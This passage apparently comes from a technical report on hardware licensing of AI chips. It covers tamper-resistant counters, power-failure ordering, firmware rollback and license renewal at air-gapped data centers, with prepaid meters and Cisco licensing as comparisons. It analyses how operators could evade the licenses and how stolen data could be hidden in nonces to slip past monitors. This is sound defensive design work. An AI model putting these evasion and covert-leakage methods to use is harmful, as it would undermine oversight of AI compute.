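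An Intel developer guide similarly warns that, for another kind of trusted program, removing the coin battery erases counters unless they have extra replay protection, and that the program can reset its own counter to zero. Counters have also become harder to find. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, last reviewed in 2021, confirms that the SGX development kit for Linux lacks them, and *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* notes that commercial systems rarely provide them.

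Replay-protected flash looks better suited to licenses. The standard for eMMC, a type of flash storage common in phones and small devices, has included a protected area since version 4.4. The manufacturer gives the processor and the memory the same secret key, which nobody can change afterward. The memory accepts a write only with a code computed from that key and the current value of the memory's write counter. Every write advances the counter, so old write commands stop working. To read the record, the processor sends a random number that the memory must include in its authenticated reply, so old replies don't work either.

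*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) uses this kind of memory for rollback protection. It lists a limit of 2<sup>32</sup> − 1 writes, about 4.3 billion, and a write time of about 20 milliseconds. It assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the counter and that whoever installs the key is honest. An AI chip's operator could try to extract the key and then imitate the memory. If every chip has a different key, the operator has to repeat that work for each chip.

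O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting ordinary flash memory inside a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, because an attacker can make a write fail by disturbing the power. They also want researchers to test today's counters and protected memories against an attacker who owns the device.

Even a sound counter fails if two copies of the license checker can run at once. Both copies might read that license 6 was the last one used, and accept license 7 before either recorded it. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 proposed systems and found that about 20% of them, including some with monotonic counters, were open to attacks that use copies. A license checker built as a circuit that exists once on each chip avoids this problem, but one that runs as a program on the server and handles licenses for several chips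 might not.

### Counters on other machines

If a chip can't protect its own record from being rewound, other machines can store a counter that shows whether the record is current. In ROTE, a program that changes its saved data also sends its new counter value to a group of other processors. After a restart, it gets the latest value from them and rejects any older saved data. The group needs *n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1 members to tolerate *f* compromised members and *u* unreachable ones, so tolerating one of each requires four. An update takes one to two milliseconds on a fast local network, and the counters never wear out.

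According to Matetic and colleagues, the only way to defeat the scheme is to reset every participating machine to its initial state. That is strong protection when the machines have different owners, but an AI data center's operator owns all of them and can switch them all off. After a full reset, the group would have no record of spent licenses. If a reset took the cluster offline for an hour and the licenses lasted 5.8 days, the operator would lose less than 1% of the cluster's working time.

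The issuer could require its own signature before a group can start afresh, but each chip would then need protected memory to record which group it belonged to. Alternatively, the group could include machines that the operator doesn't control.

Nimble, which researchers at Microsoft and several universities designed for cloud computing, is closer to that arrangement. It keeps a list that programs can add entries to but can't remove them from. Several small trusted programs, called endorsers, hold the latest entry in working memory and have no command for returning to an earlier one. To read the latest entry, a program sends a nonce, and a quorum of endorsers must sign the nonce and the entry together. Using Microsoft's cloud storage, Nimble handled about 3,000 writes a second, each taking 30 milliseconds. A million chips, each receiving two licenses a day, would need only 23 writes a second.

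Angel and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope, because current trusted execution environments don't protect against someone with physical access to the machine. The issuer or another outside party, rather than the operator, would therefore have to run the endorsers. A site without a link to that party can't use the service, and a site with one could use the same link to request a license for a fresh nonce, which makes the outside record largely unnecessary.

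Cloud computing already depends on outsiders in this way. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for protected virtual machines, relies on an outside trusted party because such machines have no monotonic counters of their own.

### Keeping no record

The remaining option is for the chip to store nothing that an operator could restore and to request a new license each time it starts, as in Petrie's main 2025 design. Nothing wears out, but the chip has to wait for a reply after every power cut.

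| Where the record is | Capacity | Time per write | What the issuer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Perhaps tens or hundreds of licenses on existing chips; 2,000 in Petrie's antifuse variant | Well under a second | The chip's check that the fuse has changed |
| TPM | 100,000 to 1.4 million writes | 25 to 82 milliseconds | A separate security chip and its connection to the AI chip |
| Intel SGX counters | About 1.05 million writes | 80 to 250 milliseconds | Flash outside the processor, which the owner can wipe |
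| Replay-protected flash | About 4.3 billion writes | 20 milliseconds | A secret key in both the chip and the memory |
| Other machines | No fixed limit | 1 to 30 milliseconds | Machines outside the operator's control |
| No lasting record | No limit | A round trip to the issuer after each power cut | The random number generator |

Keeping no record looks best for a connected site, because there is no stored number to attack. For a site that must restart without waiting for the issuer, replay-protected flash inside a sealed enclosure seems most practical, with fuses as a simpler alternative if the chip has several hundred to spare.

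### When the power fails partway through

An operator can cut the power at any moment, including partway through loading a license. Petrie's chip records license 7 as used before it adds the allowance, so if the power is cut between those steps, the owner loses that license and the operator can't load it again.

The problem becomes harder if the chip also saves its remaining allowance. It might save the allowance in a file in ordinary flash and keep a matching number in a protected counter. If it advances the counter first and loses power before saving the file, the file is one step behind. This looks exactly like a rollback, and Parno and colleagues warn that the program will then permanently refuse to continue. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) makes the same criticism, that an honest server can appear to have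 carried out a rollback attack on itself.

Nimble reverses the order. The program first saves its new data with the next number, then advances the outside record. If it crashes between the two steps, the saved data is one number ahead of the outside record, and the program advances the record when it restarts.

That order is safe only if the chip does no work until both steps are complete. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise in ElephantDP, an earlier system that rations questions about private medical or personal data. Each answer reveals a little about the people in the data, so the system has a fixed privacy budget. ElephantDP did the computation first and recorded how much of the budget it had used afterward. An attacker could therefore run the computation, observe how long it took, stop the program before it saved anything and repeat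 this without limit.

MammothDP updates its protected record before it computes. The record is a hash chain, a short fingerprint of all inputs so far, adapted from Memoir. After a crash, the system will rerun only the last input. The rerun reveals nothing new because it uses the same random numbers.

An AI chip can't copy that recovery method completely. If it repeated license 7 after a crash, the operator would get another 5.8 days of work. The chip can safely reload a license that it hasn't started to use, but it can't safely repeat the work that the license allows.

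A chip could instead deduct each hour from its allowance in advance. It would subtract the hour's cycles, save the new balance and advance the counter before starting work. The owner would lose at most an hour in a power cut, compared with an average of almost three days if the chip wipes its allowance. Running continuously for five years would take about 44,000 counter updates, which is within the limits of a TPM or replay-protected flash but not of fuses. Deducting a minute at a time would take 2.6 million updates and would wear out an Intel SGX counter in two years.

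Memoir shows that careful ordering can work on real hardware. Parno and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs of its safety, and protecting each request took 76 milliseconds. A faster version writes to permanent memory only twice each time the machine starts, so they estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years. But that version needs a backup power supply because it can't recover from a sudden power cut. Memoir assumes that the attacker can't carry out sophisticated hardware attacks, and a license issuer can't assume that about an operator.

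### Old firmware

An operator could leave the license record alone and reinstall old firmware that never checks it, unless the chip stores a minimum firmware version and blocks anything older. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* treats this as a separate problem from restoring old data, and a chip needs protection against both.

The stored minimum doesn't rise automatically when the manufacturer releases an update. Petrie points out that a chip will accept any signed version above the minimum, so a flaw in one release stays usable until the owner raises the minimum past it. An owner who plans to use the flaw won't do that voluntarily. The issuer can refuse new licenses until the chip sends a signed report showing the higher minimum, but refusal has no effect if the flaw lets the chip run without a license. Petrie therefore wants each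 version thoroughly tested before release.

The chip should raise the minimum version only after it has started successfully with the new firmware, because otherwise a failed update could leave it with no version it would accept. It should accept another license only after raising the minimum.

Firmware versions and licenses may also have to share the same fuses. If the manufacturer raised the minimum firmware version every three months for five years, it would use 20 of 100 spare fuses, leaving enough for one license every 23 days.

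### What Nvidia has made public

The main public evidence about Nvidia's protected memory is a short passage in the product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100. According to the passage, as quoted by Petrie, the H100 NVL has secure boot with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". A component called the CEC checks the firmware before letting the GPU start.

Petrie infers that the H100 must have secure permanent memory, because rollback protection needs somewhere to store the minimum version. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much of that memory is free or whether license-checking firmware could write to it. The brief's wording also suggests that the CEC is separate from the GPU. If the protected memory is in the CEC, a license record there would be only as secure as the connection between the two.

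Petrie's estimate of tens or hundreds of spare bits is therefore a guess about chips in general, not a published figure for the H100. With 300 free bits, existing chips could support his six-day sample license for almost five years. With ten, each license would have to last six months to cover five years. If Nvidia has left none free, firmware licensing on these chips would require a new request to the issuer every time a chip starts.

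## Renewing licenses in facilities cut off from the internet

If a chip needs a new license every time it starts, someone at a site with no outside connection must carry each request out of the building and bring the response back. Petrie treats hand delivery as a backup for when the network fails, but at an air-gapped site it would be routine. This matters because the data centers that an issuer would most want to control may also have the strongest reasons to disconnect.

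### Why the most important sites may be offline

The main reason to cut a facility off from the internet is to prevent theft of a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of protection, based on interviews with 32 experts. Level 4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. Level 5, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, calls for a completely isolated network. Its transfer rules should stop even approved staff from taking out large amounts of data.

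RAND made an exception for models in production use, which customers have to be able to reach. That exception may matter less at the laboratories that worry issuers most. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted detailed requirements for Level 5, mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a laboratory's models to create more and more of their value through internal research instead of serving customers. They would put the laboratory's development, training and internal use of models on a network with no external connections, and they want laboratories to have this option by 2028 or 2029.

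Military users have similar reasons to disconnect. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) calls air-gapped AI systems a strategic necessity. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that hardware mechanisms should accommodate air-gapping when possible.

Some of the security that these laboratories want would also help a license issuer. Thiergart and colleagues ask for AI chips with a permanent identity, signed reports about their own state, protection against tampering, and firmware that only the manufacturer can sign. Licensing requires nearly the same features, but the chip must resist tampering by the laboratory as well as by outsiders.

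Offline sites are likely to get longer licenses, so an operator planning to defy the issuer could falsely claim to need an air gap. The issuer should therefore have inspectors confirm that the site is isolated. It would probably need inspectors anyway, since it can't check the chips' location by timing their replies over a network.

### What may cross the boundary

Which license designs work at an offline site depends on what the site lets in and out. At the strictest sites, nothing leaves, and licenses arrive on drives that stay inside. Other sites let staff carry small files out after a check. Others have a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction, in this case inward.

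| License | Nothing leaves, drives come in | Small files leave by hand | One-way link brings data in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered, counts use | Works, but the issuer can't see stockpiles | Works, and signed reports can reveal stockpiles | Works, but the issuer can't see stockpiles |
| Made for a random nonce | Doesn't work | Works, with a long wait after each power cut | Works only if the nonces leave some other way |
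| Ends on a fixed date | Works while the chip's clock runs | Works, and the issuer can reset a clock that has lost the time | Works while the clock runs, and licenses can be short |

Numbered licenses work even at the strictest sites because the issuer can get the device IDs from the manufacturer before the chips are delivered. Nonce-based licenses fail there because the issuer never learns the nonce. Petrie's variant is the exception because the issuer can predict its block ID and license count and sign licenses in advance, but this makes stockpiling possible again.

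Over a one-way link into the facility, the issuer could send new dated licenses every day, each valid for three days. At 200 bytes per license, 100,000 chips would need only 20 megabytes a day. If the issuer stopped sending licenses, the chips would halt within three days, as fast as at a connected site, without any data leaving the building. This works only if the chips' clocks keep time. If a clock lost the time, the chip couldn't request the date over the one-way link, so an inspector might have to bring in a sealed clock that could sign the chip's nonce.

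RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities built around data diodes for running finished models. RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technology, but lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access among their constraints. Fixed software would be a problem for an issuer that wanted to require the latest firmware at each renewal. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit all external network connections, so a laboratory following their draft would probably need an exception even for a link that only carried data in.

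### A renewal by removable drive

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, lets small files out and uses nonce-based licenses. A renewal might go as follows, with illustrative times:

1. A computer inside the site collects the nonces from all the chips and writes them to a new drive (one hour).
2. Two employees check that the file has the right format and size, and approve its release (four hours).
3. A courier takes the drive to a connected office, which sends the file to the issuer (two hours).
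4. The issuer confirms that the site is still in good standing, signs the nonces and sends back the licenses (two hours).
5. Staff put the licenses on a second new drive and scan it on an isolated computer before it goes in (four hours).
6. The inside computer distributes the licenses, and each chip checks its own (one hour).

The first drive never goes back inside, because it has been plugged into an internet-connected computer and could bring in malware. With numbered licenses, the outgoing file would hold device IDs or signed reports instead of nonces, and the other steps would be the same.

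The courier may not have to travel to a remote data center. Thiergart and colleagues allow the isolated network to span several buildings connected by encrypted links, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. The nonces could be sent to that office over the isolated network, and the courier could collect them there.

These steps take 14 hours in total, or about two working days without a night shift. An offline system from the network equipment maker Cisco has a similar delay. When a customer registers a license server at its own site, there is a 48-hour wait for some older products because people sign certain certificates by hand.

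If staff make the trip every Monday and one trip fails, the gap between successful renewals will be nine days by the time they repeat it. A two-week license would leave five more days for a holiday, a storm or another failed trip. Two weeks therefore looks like the shortest practical license period for a site where staff carry drives during working hours. A three-day license would be possible if staff were on duty day and night and made the trip daily, but every trip is also a chance to smuggle something out.

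With two-week licenses, the chips could run for about 11.5 days on average after the issuer refuses to renew, counting a day for licenses already on their way back. At the speeds assumed for the example cluster, they could perform about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time. That is roughly four times as many as under the three-day license suggested for a connected site, but clearly fewer than under the 30-day license that an offline site might otherwise get.

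Power cuts are the main problem with using nonces at such a site. A chip that restarts while the drive is away generates new nonces, so the licenses on their way back won't work. With weekly trips, a restarted server would wait an average of 5.5 days for a license. At the restart rates estimated earlier (5 to 58 servers a day), between 28 and about 320 of the cluster's 12,500 servers would be waiting at any time. The site could cover for them by keeping up to 2.6% of its servers as licensed spares. Spares wouldn't help if the whole building lost power, and every chip would then stay off for at least 14 hours.

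Licenses with both a number and a date suit these sites better because the operator can load a stored spare as soon as the power returns. But each chip then needs a trustworthy clock and a record that the operator can't rewind, which are the two hardest parts to build.

### A gigabyte of random numbers

At Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes per chip, 100,000 chips would send out a gigabyte of nonces at each renewal. He acknowledges that this may raise concerns about data theft at air-gapped sites. The content is a bigger problem than the amount, because well-encrypted data looks like random numbers, and an inspector who opened the file couldn't tell nonces from stolen secrets. Thiergart and colleagues want sites to monitor outgoing data for hidden messages, but the monitors would have nothing to compare a file of random numbers with.

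Suppose a thief wanted to use weekly renewals to steal a model whose weights take up one terabyte:

| What leaves at each renewal | Amount for 100,000 chips | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Nonces, at Petrie's estimate | 1 gigabyte | 19 years |
| Nonces from 10,000 blocks per chip | 16 gigabytes | 14 months |
| A 200-byte signed report from each chip | 20 megabytes | About 960 years |
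| One hash covering all the nonces | 32 bytes | Hundreds of millions of years |

With Petrie's figure, the weights are therefore fairly safe, but smaller secrets are not. A gigabyte can hold a great deal of source code, and RAND notes that a model's architecture is so compact that an engineer could carry it out in their head. Some of RAND's experts considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

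A thief who controlled only the computer that collects the nonces would probably be noticed. If the thief replaced real nonces with stolen data, the issuer would sign that data instead, and the blocks that generated the real nonces would reject the resulting licenses. Their chips would start to fail when their allowances ran out. The thief could avoid this by keeping the real nonces and adding the stolen data as nonces for chips that don't exist, so staff should check that the file's size matches the number of chips.

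A malicious chip is more dangerous. If someone altered the random number generators during manufacturing, a block could leak data by encrypting it and using the result as its nonce. The issuer would sign the nonce and the block would accept the license, so the renewal would seem normal. Petrie lists preventing the blocks from secretly leaking data among his security goals, and suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

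Encrypting the file protects it from the courier but not from the issuer, which has to read it. A company might accept that from its own regulator, but under a treaty the issuer could include the governments most interested in the site's secrets. O'Gara and colleagues warn that fear of leaks alone could push AI developers to race harder.

Predictable nonces would prevent data from being hidden in them, because staff could calculate the expected numbers and reject any file that differed. Signed reports would leave a much smaller space for hidden data, because common signature methods include a random number that a malicious chip could use to carry it.

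### Sending one hash instead

The site could also hash its nonces together in pairs until one hash was left, as a Roughtime server does with requests, and send out only that. The issuer would sign it, and each block would receive the signature and the 27 other hashes it needed to check its own nonce. (Twenty-seven rounds of pairing can cover 134 million nonces, and 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each have 100 million.)

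The request would shrink from a gigabyte to 32 bytes, which can be written as 44 characters. The issuer's signature would take about 88 characters. Both would fit on a sheet of paper, so no drive would have to leave the site, and a guard could read everything that was taken out. Checking a line of text takes minutes, so staff could renew the license every day. This would make a three-day license practical even without a one-way link.

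Thirty-two bytes is still enough to hold an encryption key, which a thief might want. To prevent theft, two computers from different suppliers could each calculate the hash, and staff would release it only if the results matched. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require links between buildings to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Even if a thief controlled both computers, daily renewals would leak less than 12 kilobytes a year.

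The drawback is that the issuer learns almost nothing from the hash. A hash of nonces from 100,000 chips looks the same as a hash of nonces from 120,000, so an approved site could add smuggled chips to its request. The issuer could limit the total by signing the number of rounds along with the hash and having each block reject any chain with more rounds. But a limit of 27 rounds would still leave room for 34,000 extra chips.

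A list of approved chips would be more precise. The issuer already knows which chips the site bought, so it could put their permanent IDs into a second hash and sign it together with the site's hash. Each block would check that its nonce was in the site's hash and its ID was in the issuer's. A smuggled chip would fail the second check, and no ID would have to leave the site. The issuer still wouldn't know what firmware the chips were running or whether some had been moved to another building, so inspectors would have to check on site.

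Petrie's blocks can't do any of this as designed. They would need permanent IDs and extra circuitry to check the chain of hashes. The change seems worth making for an air-gapped site because it removes most of the leakage and one of the two transfers by drive.

### A license server inside the site

Alternatively, the issuer could put a license server inside the building and let it sign licenses on the issuer's behalf. The nonces would never leave the building, and a chip that lost power could get a new license in seconds. Every two weeks, someone would carry one small request outside to renew the server's own permission to sign.

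This moves the hardest engineering from 100,000 chips to one machine. The chips would need neither a clock nor a lasting record, because they would stop working soon after the server did. The server would need both, but it gives off little heat, so it could sit in the kind of sealed enclosure that banks use to protect their cryptographic keys.

The server holds a signing key in the operator's own building. An operator who extracted the key could license every chip on the site indefinitely, and the chips couldn't detect the fraud without clocks of their own. The issuer should give each site a different key, so that a key stolen from one site can't license chips at others.

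It is also unclear who would guard the server. The operator's staff couldn't, because the server has to be secure against them. The issuer's inspectors could live near the site, but the rules drafted by Thiergart and colleagues would restrict their access. Those rules require all hardware on the isolated network to be in a "Red Zone", a secure area that only people with the highest internal clearance may enter unescorted. The rules also ban cameras there, so the issuer couldn't watch the server remotely. A laboratory might make exceptions for its own government's inspectors, but probably not for a rival government's.

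Inspectors guarding the server would help most if they could erase its key. Suppose the server's permission lasts two weeks and the licenses it signs last three days. If a state seized the site and expelled the inspectors, the chips could run for up to 17 days. If the inspectors erased the key before leaving, the chips would stop within three days. The server could also require a code from an inspector every day and erase its own key if none came, but then the data center could shut down because an inspector was sick.

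If staff can carry a page out of the building every day, the single hash seems safer than a server because no signing key has to enter the building. A server makes more sense for a site that can't wait hours for licenses after a power cut and is willing to let in the issuer's guards.

### Prepaid electricity meters

Prepaid electricity meters already renew a permission offline. About 70 million of them, many in Africa and Asia, accept 20-digit codes. The customer buys a code from a shop or by phone, giving only the meter's number, and types the code into a keypad. The meter adds the electricity to its balance and cuts the supply when the balance reaches zero. It never sends anything out, so it works like a numbered license at the strictest kind of site.

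Each code contains an encrypted amount of electricity and a token identifier, which is the number of minutes from the start of 1993 to the time of sale. The meter stores the identifiers of recent codes. It rejects any code that it has already used or that is older than all those stored, so each code works only once.

The identifier has 24 bits, enough to count 16,777,216 minutes, and it ran out on November 24, 2024. After that the count would have restarted at zero, and meters would have rejected new codes as old. To prevent this, utilities had to give customers extra 20-digit codes that changed the meter's secret key, cleared its stored identifiers and moved the starting date forward. Eskom, South Africa's state utility, still had well over a million meters to update when the deadline passed. Those households could use their remaining balance but couldn't load new codes. Eskom suspected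 many of them of bypassing their meters.

A chip license should have a serial number long enough not to run out during the chip's life, and the issuer should rehearse replacing its signing key before it has to. Criminals broke into Eskom's prepaid electricity vending system and generated codes that meters accepted as if they had been paid for. A stolen signing key would similarly let thieves generate licenses that chips would accept.

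### Pay-as-you-go solar devices

Solar companies use similar codes to sell lamps and home power kits in installments. In OpenPAYGO, an open-source system, the customer pays by phone and receives a code, typically nine digits, that unlocks the device for a number of days. The device and the company's server share a secret key and a count of the codes so far, so an old code doesn't match the new count. Once the customer has paid in full, a final code unlocks the device permanently.

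Companies have sold millions of kits on plans like this. But the device has to count the days itself, using a cheap clock in the customer's home. Anyone who can stop the clock or wire around the lock gets free power. A nine-digit code is also short enough to guess unless the device limits attempts.

Meters and solar kits show that ordinary people can carry permissions to devices by hand on a very large scale, but they are poor evidence about the security of AI chip licenses. Their codes are too short to hold a modern digital signature, so every device has to store a secret key. An AI chip can instead check a long signature with a public key. A utility can also stay in business while some of its customers cheat, whereas a license scheme for AI could fail if a single owner unlocked 10,000 chips.

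### Cisco's license reservation

Cisco's License Reservation, which is for network equipment at fully air-gapped sites, is the closest match to a data center's situation. The device generates a request code containing its identity and a sequence number, in an alphabet designed to prevent typing mistakes. Someone enters the code on Cisco's website and brings back a signed file that names the device, the licenses and, where relevant, their start and end dates. To return a license, the customer removes it from the device, which produces a return code as proof.

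This works for small numbers of devices. Above about 30, Cisco recommends a license server at the customer's site, which can synchronize with Cisco by exchanging files. One reason is the work of replacing broken equipment. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have failures every day, so it would need similar automation from the start.

To comply with US export controls, Cisco also requires a key tied to one device before some of its products will run restricted features, such as fast, strong encryption.

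When Cisco equipment that reports online loses contact, its authorization expires after 90 days, but most hardware products then only log error messages, and several software products restrict new features. Cisco's system is therefore weak evidence of whether customers would accept chips that stop. If an AI chip halted at the same point, a paperwork problem would cause an outage, and the chip's owner would have far more reason to attack the lock.
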